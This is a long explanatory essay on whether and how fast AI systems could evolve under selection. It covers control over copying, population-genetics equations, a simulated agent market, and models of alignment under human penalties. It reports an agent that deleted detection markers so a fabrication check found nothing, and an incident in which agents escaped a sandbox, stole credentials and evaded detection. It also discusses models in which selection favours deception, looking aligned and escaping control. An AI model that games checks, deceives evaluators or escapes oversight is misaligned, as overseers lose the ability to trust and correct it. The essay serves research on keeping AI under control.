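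In their reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of going without a technology. His examples include the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID pandemic over fears of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. He accepts that a narrower principle might apply to irreversible catastrophes, and he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. His objection hardly applies to that ban, because it would give up few of AI's benefits.

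Müller and colleagues have also conceded, according to an article in the technology magazine Stuff, that AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe if people keep a breeder's control over it. They had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals. They now agree that AI may be only at the start of such a history, and say they meant that regulators could have acted on known routes of infection. The views of Boudry and his co-author, Friederich, have also moved closer together. Friederich now worries less that evolution will make AI selfish, though he still fears other disasters, while Boudry takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously than he did before he read Hendrycks. They all think that blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous, so the main open question is how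 firmly people still control the copying.

### Who controls the copying in late 2026

A company has the most control over models that it runs only on servers it owns or rents. It holds the weights and decides how many copies to run, when to retire a model and what to build next. Customers can influence these decisions by paying or leaving, but they can't copy the model.

Developers of open-weight models give up this control on the day of release and can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. People still do the copying, so these models are domesticated, but no single owner could stop a lineage. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under "absolute and complete" centralised human control. That is no longer possible for models that are already public.

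*Robot Evolution* proposes that evolving robots reproduce only in a few centres, where staff could count them, limit daily production, test new ones for safety and shut the whole process down. This suits robots because making one takes a workshop full of equipment. Copying software takes only a computer with enough memory, and there are many of those. But a copy of a large model does nothing until it runs on suitable hardware, which someone has to own or rent. Chip sales and cloud accounts are therefore the nearest equivalent to a reproduction centre, though they are much easier to bypass.

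AI systems also take a growing part in making their successors. Besides the Darwin Gödel Machine, Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs, and can combine this with updates to the underlying model. Such cases involve three jobs: writing the new variants, choosing which ones to keep, and supplying the computers they run on. Dog breeders didn't create the mutations in their dogs, but they kept control by choosing which dogs bred and supplying what the dogs needed to live. AI that writes most of its own code can remain domesticated in the same way if people keep doing the other two jobs. People risk losing control when AI systems also choose which versions to keep and can obtain their own computers. Boudry and Friederich argue that even then the selection would not be blind, because intelligent systems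 would plan their own development, but this gives little reassurance to people who have no part in the planning.

Experiments that Müller and colleagues cite show that some AI systems can already do part of the third job, by breaking into computers and running copies of themselves there. Readers of Boudry's post point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One reader says the agents stole credentials, moved their control system between public services over a weekend and used swarms of short-lived computing environments to avoid detection. This reader concludes that the boundary between domesticated and feral has collapsed.

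The incident makes it hard to accept Boudry's statement that AI has been under "total domestication" for its whole existence. But to become a feral population, the agents would have had to keep producing successors outside OpenAI's control. Darwinian evolution would also have required those successors to differ and pass on their differences. The attack is evidence that control over where AI systems run can fail suddenly, but much weaker evidence that a lineage of AI systems could support itself for months.

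### Signs that control is weakening

Rana and Singh list five properties to help regulators recognise a system that could evolve: the system can start new instances by itself; its prompts, memories or code persist and are passed on; it has ways to vary them; something selects among the results; and it has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots. They also propose conditions for release, such as a ban on agents that acquire cloud computing on their own. The table combines their proposals with the three jobs.

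| Question | Control is firm | Control is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts new copies? | A person approves each deployment | Agents deploy copies without approval |
| Who supplies the computers? | The owner, with a spending limit | Agents rent machines, earn money to pay for them or break into them |
| Who writes the changes? | People, or AI whose changes people review | Agents rewrite their prompts, tools or code while running, and nobody reviews the result |
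| Who decides which versions stay? | People, who revise the test when it rewards the wrong thing | An automatic score that nobody checks, or the versions' own ability to avoid removal |
| Can anyone trace where a version came from? | Records cover prompts, memories, tools and merged models | Agents pass on memories or code that no record covers |
| What can the agents reach? | A closed environment, with independent logs of risky actions | Open networks and other organisations' systems, without such logs |
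| Can people withdraw a version? | Yes, and they have tested this in unfamiliar conditions | Copies keep running after the owner has recalled them |

The signs matter most in combination. An agent that rewrites its own memory but can't start copies of itself is a single system that learns. An agent that starts only identical copies can do damage, as a computer virus does, but it won't improve through selection. An agent that does both, on machines its owner doesn't control, could start a lineage that evolves through selection.

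For the same reason, the share of copies an owner can locate may be misleading. A company that can locate 9,990 of its 10,000 running agents has found 99.9 per cent of them. If the other ten can't copy themselves, they will probably disappear when someone switches off their servers. But if their number doubles every week and nobody finds them, they will outnumber the rest in ten weeks.

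## Predicting the direction of change

Once we know who keeps and drops the variants, we can often correctly predict that the traits they reward will become more common. But a rewarded trait can decline, and a trait that nobody rewards or punishes can change a great deal. Two equations from population genetics show when to expect these exceptions.

### The Price equation

The American population geneticist George Price published the first equation in the early 1970s. It gives the change in a population's average from one generation to the next, for any trait we can express as a number. Let z be an individual's value of the trait, w the number of successors it leaves, and z′ the average value among those successors. With a bar for the population average, the equation is

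Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w(z′ − z)]/w̄.

The first term measures selection. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The second term measures change in transmission, the average difference between successors and their parents. E is the average over all parents, and the w gives more weight to parents with more successors. For prompts, the second term includes every edit that a person or program makes while copying.

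Suppose a company has 100 agents whose prompts tell them to check each answer one, two or three times, and the agents that check more get copied more:

| Checks in the prompt | Agents | Successors per agent | Successors | Average checks in the successors' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0 | 40 | 2.0 |

The agents start with an average of 1.7 checks. If the successors had exactly their parents' prompts, they would average 2.1, so the selection term is +0.4. But whoever copies the prompts tends to cut instructions that look repetitive. The transmission term is therefore 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.55. The average falls by 0.15 to 1.55, even though the most careful agents leave more than three times as many successors as the least careful. The trends that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face, such as shorter model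 cards, belong to the transmission term because they are differences between parents and children.

The Price equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every population and can't forecast anything by itself. A forecaster has to estimate both terms and give a reason to expect them to stay similar. The covariance in one generation may be due to luck, and it shrinks as the losing variants disappear.

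*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation and applies it to fitness. If successors match their parents exactly, only the first term remains, and mean fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. This is a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example, the variance is 0.28 and the mean is 1, so mean fitness would rise to 1.28. Mean fitness can't fall with perfect copying, because variance is never negative.

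With imperfect copying, the fittest design can even lose to a worse one. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth of a population around a single peak in a fitness landscape:

growth = f_max × (2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2).

Here f_max is the fitness at the peak, d is the number of traits, and ν is the square of the ratio of the typical copying error to the peak's width. With two traits, a population on a peak of height 10 that is only as wide as a typical error (ν = 1) grows 3.8-fold per generation. On a peak half as high but ten times as wide (ν = 0.01), it grows 4.5-fold, because fewer offspring land in places where they do badly. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments with viruses that confirmed it. A prompt that works very well but fails when anyone changes a word is like the high, narrow peak.

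### Correlated traits

The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to calculate the effects of selection on correlated traits in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983). For two traits, the changes in the averages are

Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂.

Each β is a selection gradient, the proportional change in fitness from one more unit of that trait while the other stays the same. G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the heritable variances of the two traits, and G₁₂ is their heritable covariance. The equations are approximate and work best when traits vary smoothly and change a little at a time. The G values can also change as the population evolves.

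Suppose agents differ in how many tokens (words or pieces of words) they write per answer and in how often they are right. The heritable standard deviations are 100 tokens and 20 percentage points, and the correlation between the two traits is 0.8. Then G₁₁ is 10,000, G₂₂ is 400 and G₁₂ is 0.8 × 100 × 20 = 1,600. If each extra token lowers fitness by 0.2 per cent and accuracy has no direct effect on fitness, then β₁ = −0.002 and β₂ = 0. Each round, average token use falls by 20, and average accuracy falls by 3.2 points because of its correlation with token use.

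Under the same equations, accuracy stops declining only if each point of accuracy raises fitness by 0.8 per cent. If each point raises fitness by only 0.4 per cent, accuracy still falls by 1.6 points a round, so customers who pay for accuracy could get less of it every month.

### The simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues built a market in which such a decline could happen. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, they all got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

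Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, it paid nothing for wrong answers but one unit for every token it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, a program chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a varied version of its prompt. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts received the payment rule or any feedback, so they could not plan for the market.

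An agent therefore broke even at 80 per cent accuracy in one market and at 100 tokens per answer in the other. The first agents were right about 37 per cent of the time and wrote about 310 tokens, so on average they lost more than 200 units a round in either market. The averages over ten runs changed as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Agents replaced per round |
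|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market although nothing there penalised it. The model multiplies better when it writes out the steps, and the surviving prompts told it not to (one began "You are a silent calculator"). Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and about the same within each condition. This is probably close to Lande and Arnold's G₁₂, because the agents differed only in a prompt that their successors inherited, but measuring G₁₂ itself would require comparing parents with their successors. In the last round, the average agent still wrote more than the break-even 100 tokens, so the change had probably not finished.

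The neutral condition had no money or bankruptcy. Each round, the program replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of agents also chosen at random. This makes the selection term of the Price equation zero on average, so any consistent trend has to come from the rewriting. Accuracy rose by 29 points, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests). Pilgrim and colleagues accept that Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate, which would raise accuracy without any selection.

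Selection was probably not responsible for the whole 57-point rise in the accuracy market, because the neutral agents made about half of that rise without it. The neutral agents also went through more than twice as many rewrites, however, so the bias in the accuracy market was probably smaller than that. The accuracy market still finished significantly higher than the neutral condition, at 94 per cent against 67. In the token market, selection probably had to overcome the bias, so its effect was larger than the measured fall from 37 to 10 per cent. The extra tokens in the accuracy market were not significantly different from the neutral result, so they may be due to the rewriting.

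All the prompts descended from one that described the agent as an assistant for an arithmetic-answering service. A forecast based on this stated goal would have been the same for both markets and badly wrong for one. But the prompts evolved, and by the end some agents were instructed to double-check their calculations and others to respond as fast as possible. Someone who read those later prompts could have predicted the agents' behaviour quite well. A lineage's original purpose is therefore a poor guide to its later behaviour if selection can change the text that states the purpose.

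The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, so it can't show how common such side effects are. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that writing out the steps improves accuracy, and they tuned some of the settings in a pilot. An agent with a calculator could give short, correct answers, and customers who checked the answers would leave an agent that is wrong nine times out of ten. The experiment also provides no evidence for the correlation that worries Müller and colleagues, between cognitive ability and the tendency to escape. But it does show that an unrewarded trait can collapse within 25 rounds without any agent intending it.

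### Selection on a score

The researchers used the simulated market to see where the payment rule would lead. More often, people choose a score because they hope it measures what they want. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment in which the score did this and one in which it partly failed.

A coding agent's chance of being picked from the archive to rewrite itself rises roughly with its test score and falls with the number of children it already has. The underlying language model stays the same. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. The improvement carried over to conditions that played no part in the selection, so the skill that the score was meant to measure had improved too. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,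 the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent and the original 19 per cent.

The second experiment was about agents reporting invented results for tests they had not run, which sometimes happened when their working record grew long. To detect this, the researchers had the program add special markers to the record whenever an agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. Agents received a score from 0 to 2, with higher scores meaning fewer fabrications.

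After 150 rounds, the second-best agent scored 1.67 and had made some real progress. The best agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the problem remained. If parents are chosen in proportion to their scores, this agent would become a parent about 20 per cent more often than the second-best. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that such tricks were more frequent when the code was visible.

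This was one agent in one run, scored on three tasks, and the researchers caught it by looking at the changes in its code. Still, it shows why we can't tell from the score alone in which direction a population is changing. The Price equation uses the covariance between a trait and the number of successors, and here the trick had a higher covariance with success than the repair did.

### AI systems that design their successors

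Harris models what happens when most changes come from AI systems that design their own successors. Such a system could design a successor very different from itself, so Harris replaces the fitness landscape with an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program designs its successors with fixed probabilities, and no program appears twice. People can't change what a program designs, but they control its fitness because they decide how much computing power its successors get. The model leaves out communication between programs, the merging of code and any reaction by the programs to what people do.

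Under these assumptions, fitness does not have to rise. If every program designs only slightly worse programs, people have nothing better to choose, and fitness can fall towards zero. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line of descendants multiplies per generation over a very long time. Suppose two lines each start with one program. Line A triples in the first generation, then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. Line B stays the same size in the first generation, then grows by a factor of 1.5. After five generations, B is larger (about 5.1 programs against 4.4), and A's share of the total then shrinks towards zero.

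Today's best performer may therefore be a poor guide to which lineage will dominate. Engineers have begun to account for this. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search with a measure for an agent's whole clade (the agent and its descendants).

Harris then adds two conditions under which fitness does rise. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy that will only ever copy itself. The population can't lose a good design, because locked copies of it keep multiplying while other lines change. Eventually, almost all programs have close to the highest fitness that any line can reach. This is reassuring only if fitness reflects what people want and no single program can cause a catastrophe, because the result covers almost all programs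 rather than every one.

The most worrying result is that selection can favour deception along with capability. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from real capability and what it gains from misleading the people who judge it, and programs inherit the two independently. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, only a program with the maximum of both reaches the highest possible fitness of 13. Under the two conditions above, the population therefore evolves towards maximum capability and maximum deception.

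The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that deception will keep benefiting programs, but judges who discover it may change how they judge. It also leaves out trade-offs, such as when a program has to divide limited effort between doing the task and looking good. Even so, deception should spread wherever it gains a program more computing than it uses. Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving people. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit the tests, as the agent that removed its markers did.

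### Alignment as insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a population of AI instances and let people respond to them. Each instance is a fixed amount of computing. It can put all its resources into making more instances, or use a fraction c of them to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call providing this service aligned behaviour, whatever the system's goals are. Each lineage has a heritable probability of behaving this way.

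Selection need not eliminate aligned instances, even though they make fewer copies in normal times, because being worth restoring can protect them from total loss. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, and in each AI generation there is a probability p that a shock hits them all at once. People then restore some of them, an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. This matters because growth multiplies over the generations, so a lineage that doubles nine times and then loses everything has no descendants.

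If people give no other rewards, the share of aligned behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

or 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. The formula applies when s is above one half. The ratio h_A/h_H compares how well the AI can restore itself with how well people can restore it. Take p = 5 per cent and c = 10 per cent. If people always restore the right instances and the AI can't restore itself, selection favours 50 per cent aligned behaviour. If people are right 95 per cent of the time, this drops to 45 per cent. If the AI can also restore itself a fifth as well as people can, it drops to 24 per cent, and once the ratio reaches about 0.42 it is zero.

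The AI can become less dependent on people even if its technology doesn't improve. If people can restore only a fixed amount, a growing AI population leaves less help for each instance, which weakens the incentive to be useful to people. Partial alignment may also be too little for people to survive. In one set of simulations, human help became more valuable to the AI as the human population grew, and the AI did people more harm as its own population grew. Alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs, which had identical starting conditions but different random sequences of shocks.

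A mixture of behaviours works as insurance only if the instances of a lineage choose independently. If they all act together, the fastest-growing lineage is either always aligned or always self-directed. Copies of one model probably behave more alike than the main results assume, so the smooth decline from 50 per cent to zero may in practice be a sudden switch.

### When people stop controlling replication

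Lo and Zhao also consider what people can achieve while they still control replication, as they do under domestication. If people judge an instance to be self-directed, they penalise it by making fewer copies of it. An instance can respond by complying, by making itself look aligned ("display"), or by replicating outside human control ("escape"). In their example, compliance reduces an instance's growth by 10 per cent, display by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent, and people misjudge 10 per cent of instances. The table shows each type's growth relative to that of an instance with no such reductions or penalties.

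| Cut in copies | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Fastest-growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Compliance prevails only if the penalty for being judged non-compliant is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty doesn't outweigh the disadvantage of complying. A stronger one does too much harm to compliant instances that people misjudge, while instances that put resources into appearing compliant avoid it completely. More accurate judgement would widen the range. As in the behavioral selection model, instances that behave well under evaluation may behave very differently later.

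When control ends, the penalties disappear, and the population moves towards whatever people's remaining responses favour. Control can change how common aligned lineages are when it ends, but not which lineage grows fastest afterwards. If people restore instances regardless of how they behaved, alignment only reduces fitness. If it reduces fitness by 5 per cent per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls over that time to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, of its initial value.

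The decline is slower if people keep favouring aligned instances, because the lineages then differ less in how fast they grow. In three simulated cases of this kind, at least 87 per cent of behaviour was still aligned on average during the first human generation after control ended. In the long run, selection favoured aligned shares of only 48, 20 and 38 per cent. Good behaviour soon after people give up control is therefore weak evidence that it will last.

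Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of quantities such as p and s. Their treatment of people is less convincing than their treatment of AI. In one part of the model, people inherit the willingness to judge AI systems carefully, and this trait dies out if careful people bear the burden while everyone shares the benefit. But governments and companies can change their rules within months, and they can make everyone share the cost of evaluation through taxes or fees. That would remove the free-riding problem, though only while people can still withhold something the AI systems need.

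## Predicting the speed of change and whether error correction stops it

Forecasters who agree on the direction of change can still disagree about whether it will take a month or ten thousand years. Many people in AI safety assume that evolution is too slow to matter for AI. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen traces the argument for this to posts by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He worked out the speed of natural selection in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007).

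### How long a better variant takes to spread

In Yudkowsky's example, carriers of a mutation have 3 per cent more children than everyone else. If the mutation spreads at all, it takes an average of 768 generations to reach everyone in a population of 100,000, and 875 generations in a population of 500,000.

These figures take only a little algebra. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + s, where s is the advantage. In a population of size N, the ratio starts near 1/N, with one carrier, and ends near N, with one non-carrier left. It therefore has to grow by a factor of N², and the number of generations is

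t = 2 ln N / ln(1 + s) ≈ 2 ln N / s.

With a population of N = 100,000 and an advantage of s = 0.03, the formula gives 2 × 11.51/0.03, or 768 generations. Population size matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula, whereas doubling the advantage halves the time. Most of the 768 generations pass while the variant is either very rare or nearly universal. The variant takes only about 146 generations to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the population.

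Even a variant with a 3 per cent advantage usually disappears before it spreads, since its chance of spreading is only about 6 per cent. Suppose a carrier's number of successors follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1 + s, where s is the advantage, and let p be the chance that a line starting from one carrier survives. The line dies out only if every successor's line does, so 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p). When s is small, the solution is close to p = 2s.

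A useful mutation therefore has to arise about 17 times, on average, before it spreads. Yudkowsky considers a population of a million with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, in which any particular mutation arises about once every 100 generations. A mutation that goes on to spread then takes about 1,700 generations to arise, longer than the 921 generations it takes to spread.

Complex features evolve even more slowly, because their parts have to spread one after another. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a second gene gives a 5 per cent advantage only to individuals that already carry a first gene. While 1 per cent of the population carries the first gene, the second gene's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and post it on the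 internet.

How long 768 generations take depends on the population. At 25 years per generation, roughly the human figure, they take 19,200 years. At one week per generation they take just under 15 years, and at one hour, 32 days. Advantages can also be much larger than 3 per cent. In the imaginary company that ranks its agents every month, hasty agents gained on careful ones by a factor of 2.5 a month, so hasty agents, starting from one, would take over a population of 100,000 in about 25 months. In the simulated market, accuracy collapsed within 25 rounds. Yudkowsky's calculation is sound, but its result describes animals with small advantages and long generations rather than selection in general.

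The formula assumes that the advantage stays constant, that each individual inherits from one parent, and that no better variant appears in the meantime. It also assumes that new individuals keep replacing old ones. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines tiny self-copying machines that consume the whole Earth and then hardly ever break. Less than one generation might then pass before the sun dies, so the machines would barely evolve however fast they could copy themselves.

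### What Ellen's objections change

In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen calls Yudkowsky's account an oversimplification and thinks it leads to even larger mistakes about artificial life. Ellen's four objections affect the calculation in different ways.

Ellen's main point is that a fully autonomous AI would not have to wait for random mutations, because its own learning would constantly produce new code. If that learning produced the right change once per generation instead of once every 100 generations, the wait in Yudkowsky's example would fall from 1,700 generations to 17, but the change would still take 921 generations to spread.

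But learning also affects the direction of change. Yudkowsky makes this point about firms, where people create intricate designs and bankruptcy only removes some of them. Choosing the best of eight designs adds three bits of information (2³ = 8), while the design may take thousands of bits to specify. A thousand rounds of selection could add three thousand bits, but only if later redesigns preserve the earlier choices. So the more an AI's learning speeds up its evolution, the more the result depends on what the learning is aimed at. This is a difficulty for Ellen's theory, in which selection eventually overrides the AI's aims.

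Horizontal transfer also makes variants spread faster. If each carrier passes the variant to an average of 0.2 randomly chosen individuals per generation, in addition to its normal advantage, the time falls from 768 generations to about 100. A software update that a developer sends to every machine spreads in a single step. However, transfer speeds up whatever gets copied, including variants that don't benefit their carriers. It also speeds the spread of software far more than that of hardware. By Ellen's figures, code can spread in milliseconds while new hardware takes weeks to make, and Ellen's conclusion depends on mines, factories and power stations.

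Ellen's third point is that no variant has a fixed advantage. A trait that is slightly harmful in most years might be the only thing that saves its carriers in an extreme drought, and it would then go from rare to universal in one generation. More ordinary fluctuations tend to slow a variant's spread. If a variant gains 3 per cent in half of all generations and loses 2 per cent in the other half, it needs about 4,900 generations to take over instead of 768. This objection makes any estimate less certain, but it doesn't give a reason to expect faster change.

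An AI would start with working functions taken from human designs and data. This saves the time evolution would need to build them, which is most of the total time for a complex function. It doesn't change the formula for how a variant spreads.

### Eigen's error threshold

So far we have assumed that copies are perfect apart from the occasional useful mutation. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out what happens when errors are common. As Harris presents the model, each type reproduces at its own rate, and a table gives the probability that one type's offspring belong to another type. With a limited number of types, the population normally settles into a stable mixture of the most successful types and their mutants.

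If there are too many errors, the best type is lost. Suppose it consists of L units, such as DNA letters, and each unit has a probability u of being wrong in the copy. The chance of an error-free copy is (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−uL). If the best type makes A times as many copies as its competitors, it keeps its place only if A × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, which means

uL < ln A.

The left side is the average number of errors per copy, counting only errors that matter. A type that copies itself twice as often as its competitors can tolerate up to 0.69 errors per copy. A type with a 3 per cent advantage can tolerate only 0.03, or about one error in 34 copies. Small improvements therefore accumulate only where copying is very accurate.

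Copying accuracy also affects which variant wins, as in the survival of the flattest. Caltech describes an experiment with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves. The researchers picked 12 pairs in which the organism that had evolved at the lower mutation rate copied itself 1.5 times as fast as its partner. When they raised the mutation rate, the advantage eventually switched to the slower organism in every pair.

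### Checksums and comparison among copies

Computers can keep copying errors far below Eigen's threshold by using checksums, which are short numbers that a program calculates from a file. If a copy's checksum differs from the original's, the program throws the copy away and tries again.

Suppose a billion machines each copy a file once a second, and one copy in a thousand contains an error. That makes a million bad copies a second. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a bad copy passes the check by chance about every 72 minutes. A 256-bit checksum has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Over 500 years, the machines would make about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bad copies, and the chance that even one of them passed would be about 1 in 10⁶¹.

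Files can also decay in storage. A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggests that an AI could keep many copies of itself that repeatedly check one another and switch off any that have changed. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, and a majority vote among the copies sets its value, then with three copies a terabyte file of 8 × 10¹² bits would still have about 24 wrong bits after each check. With nine copies, the same bit would have to flip in at least five of them to cause an error, so the file would come out wrong about once in 10¹⁵ checks, or once in almost three trillion years at one check a day.

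Both calculations assume that errors are random and that copies fail independently. If a faulty update reaches all nine copies, they will all match and the vote will not correct the fault.

Designers can also keep selection from acting on copying errors. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* describes a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions that self-copying machines use. One wrong bit would scramble all the instructions, so no machine could inherit a slightly different version. A commenter on the post points out that this matters even if complex new abilities evolve slowly, over many steps, because a single error could be disastrous if it disabled a circuit that stops a machine from copying itself indefinitely.

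Self-replicating machines can pass on physical errors that are not in their instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a warning from C. Phoenix that a robot arm with a construction fault might build arms with the same fault, even if the blueprint hasn't changed, much as a lathe can pass on an error in its screw. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen but expects such faults to have little effect on reproduction. In his example, a lucky fault lets a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, an advantage of one in a hundred million. In a population of a trillion machines, the fault would need about 5.5 billion generations, or 175,000 years, to take over. Larger faults could spread faster, but most large changes to a working machine make it worse.

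None of these methods stops deliberate change. When engineers or an AI system write a new version of a program, they calculate a new checksum, which then guarantees that every copy matches the new version. Accurate copying can even make selection among such versions more effective, because an improvement doesn't get lost. *To evolve or not to evolve*, which proposes safeguards for self-replicating machines, recommends error-correcting codes to prevent evolution and, separately, fixed neural weights to prevent the machines from learning while they operate.

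### Errors without a reference copy

Ellen's critics have a strong case on random errors. One commenter on *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* observes that computers already copy software perfectly on a huge scale, so neither cosmic rays nor worn-out hardware will make it evolve. Ellen agrees that a computer can repair a flipped bit if it has a stored copy to compare against. Ellen and the critics disagree about errors in what a system has learned.

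Ellen argues that such errors become harder to define as the system grows. A list of forbidden words can't separate harmful text from harmless text, because "kill" may be part of a threat, a film title or a sentence about blocking a law. Someone may have altered a neural network's weights so that it behaves normally for weeks, until it meets a rare trigger. In a self-maintaining AI with its own mines and power stations, harm could come from how many parts interact, even if each part does what its designers intended. No one has a reference copy of correct behaviour that covers all these cases.

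Ellen is right that a checksum can't solve this problem, because it detects that a system has changed, and a system that learns has to change. Error correction could preserve the fixed core of goals that one of Ellen's commenters proposed, but today's neural networks store goals and knowledge in the same weights, so training that adds knowledge can also alter the goals.

However, a controller has other ways to limit drift. A capable AI could test each change on an isolated copy of itself, compare the results with the old version's, and undo the change if behaviour got worse. As with the rule-breaking agents, even imperfect checks can stop a variant from spreading. Removing 3 per cent of its carriers in each generation, for example, is enough to cancel a 3 per cent advantage. This works only for variants that the checks can detect, and digital-evolution experiments have found that filtering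 can favour variants the filter misses.

How much drift escapes correction depends on how rare the harmful behaviour is and whether anyone recognises it. If a fault appears in one task in a million, testers need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A fleet of agents that handles 30 million tasks a day would show the same fault about 30 times a day. Monitoring after release can catch many faults that testing missed, if their effects are visible and still reversible.

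### Landry's estimate of 500 years

Landry estimates that selection among the parts of a fully autonomous AI would cause "ecosystem-wide extinction" in less than 500 years. *The convergent dynamic we missed* reports this figure and gives four reasons for it: the AI starts with working functions, standardised hardware lets code spread quickly, machines can make new parts in days to months, and the Earth is so far from ideal for machines that they would change it in large steps.

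These reasons all point to faster change, but Ellen doesn't derive a number from them, and in the later post describes the rate calculations as "above my paygrade". Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg had planned to go through some of the reasoning at a workshop but discussed other things instead. The figure of 500 years is therefore one person's judgement, with no published derivation.

Ellen compares it with the 3.4 billion years or more that life on Earth took to produce a species able to kill people everywhere. To take 500 years instead, the process would have to run 6.8 million times as fast. Making a part takes four weeks, while a human generation takes 25 years, which accounts for a factor of about 330. The other reasons would have to account for the remaining factor of about 21,000. That isn't absurd, because a fully autonomous AI would by definition start with many abilities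 that took life billions of years to evolve. But for the same reason, the history of life is a poor baseline for predicting what such an AI would do next.

Suppose an AI has a billion parts and replaces each one when it fails, after five years. The formula for spread then implies that a variant starting in a single part needs an advantage of about 51 per cent to take over within 500 years, which is 100 generations. If the AI replaced every part each month, an advantage of about 0.7 per cent would be enough. Ellen's point that factories can make hardware within weeks doesn't settle which case is more realistic, because a chip that takes weeks to make may stay in use for years. A growing AI would add parts faster than it lost them, which would shorten the generations, but only until it ran short of materials or energy.

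An AI could also redesign all its parts at once. That could be very fast, but it would result from planning. The redesign would support Landry's estimate only if it came from selection that the planner failed to control.

The 500 years would begin only when a fully autonomous AI existed. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra says that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Even if she is right, her forecast doesn't support any particular estimate of how long the period after that would last.

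### The extrapolation of energy use

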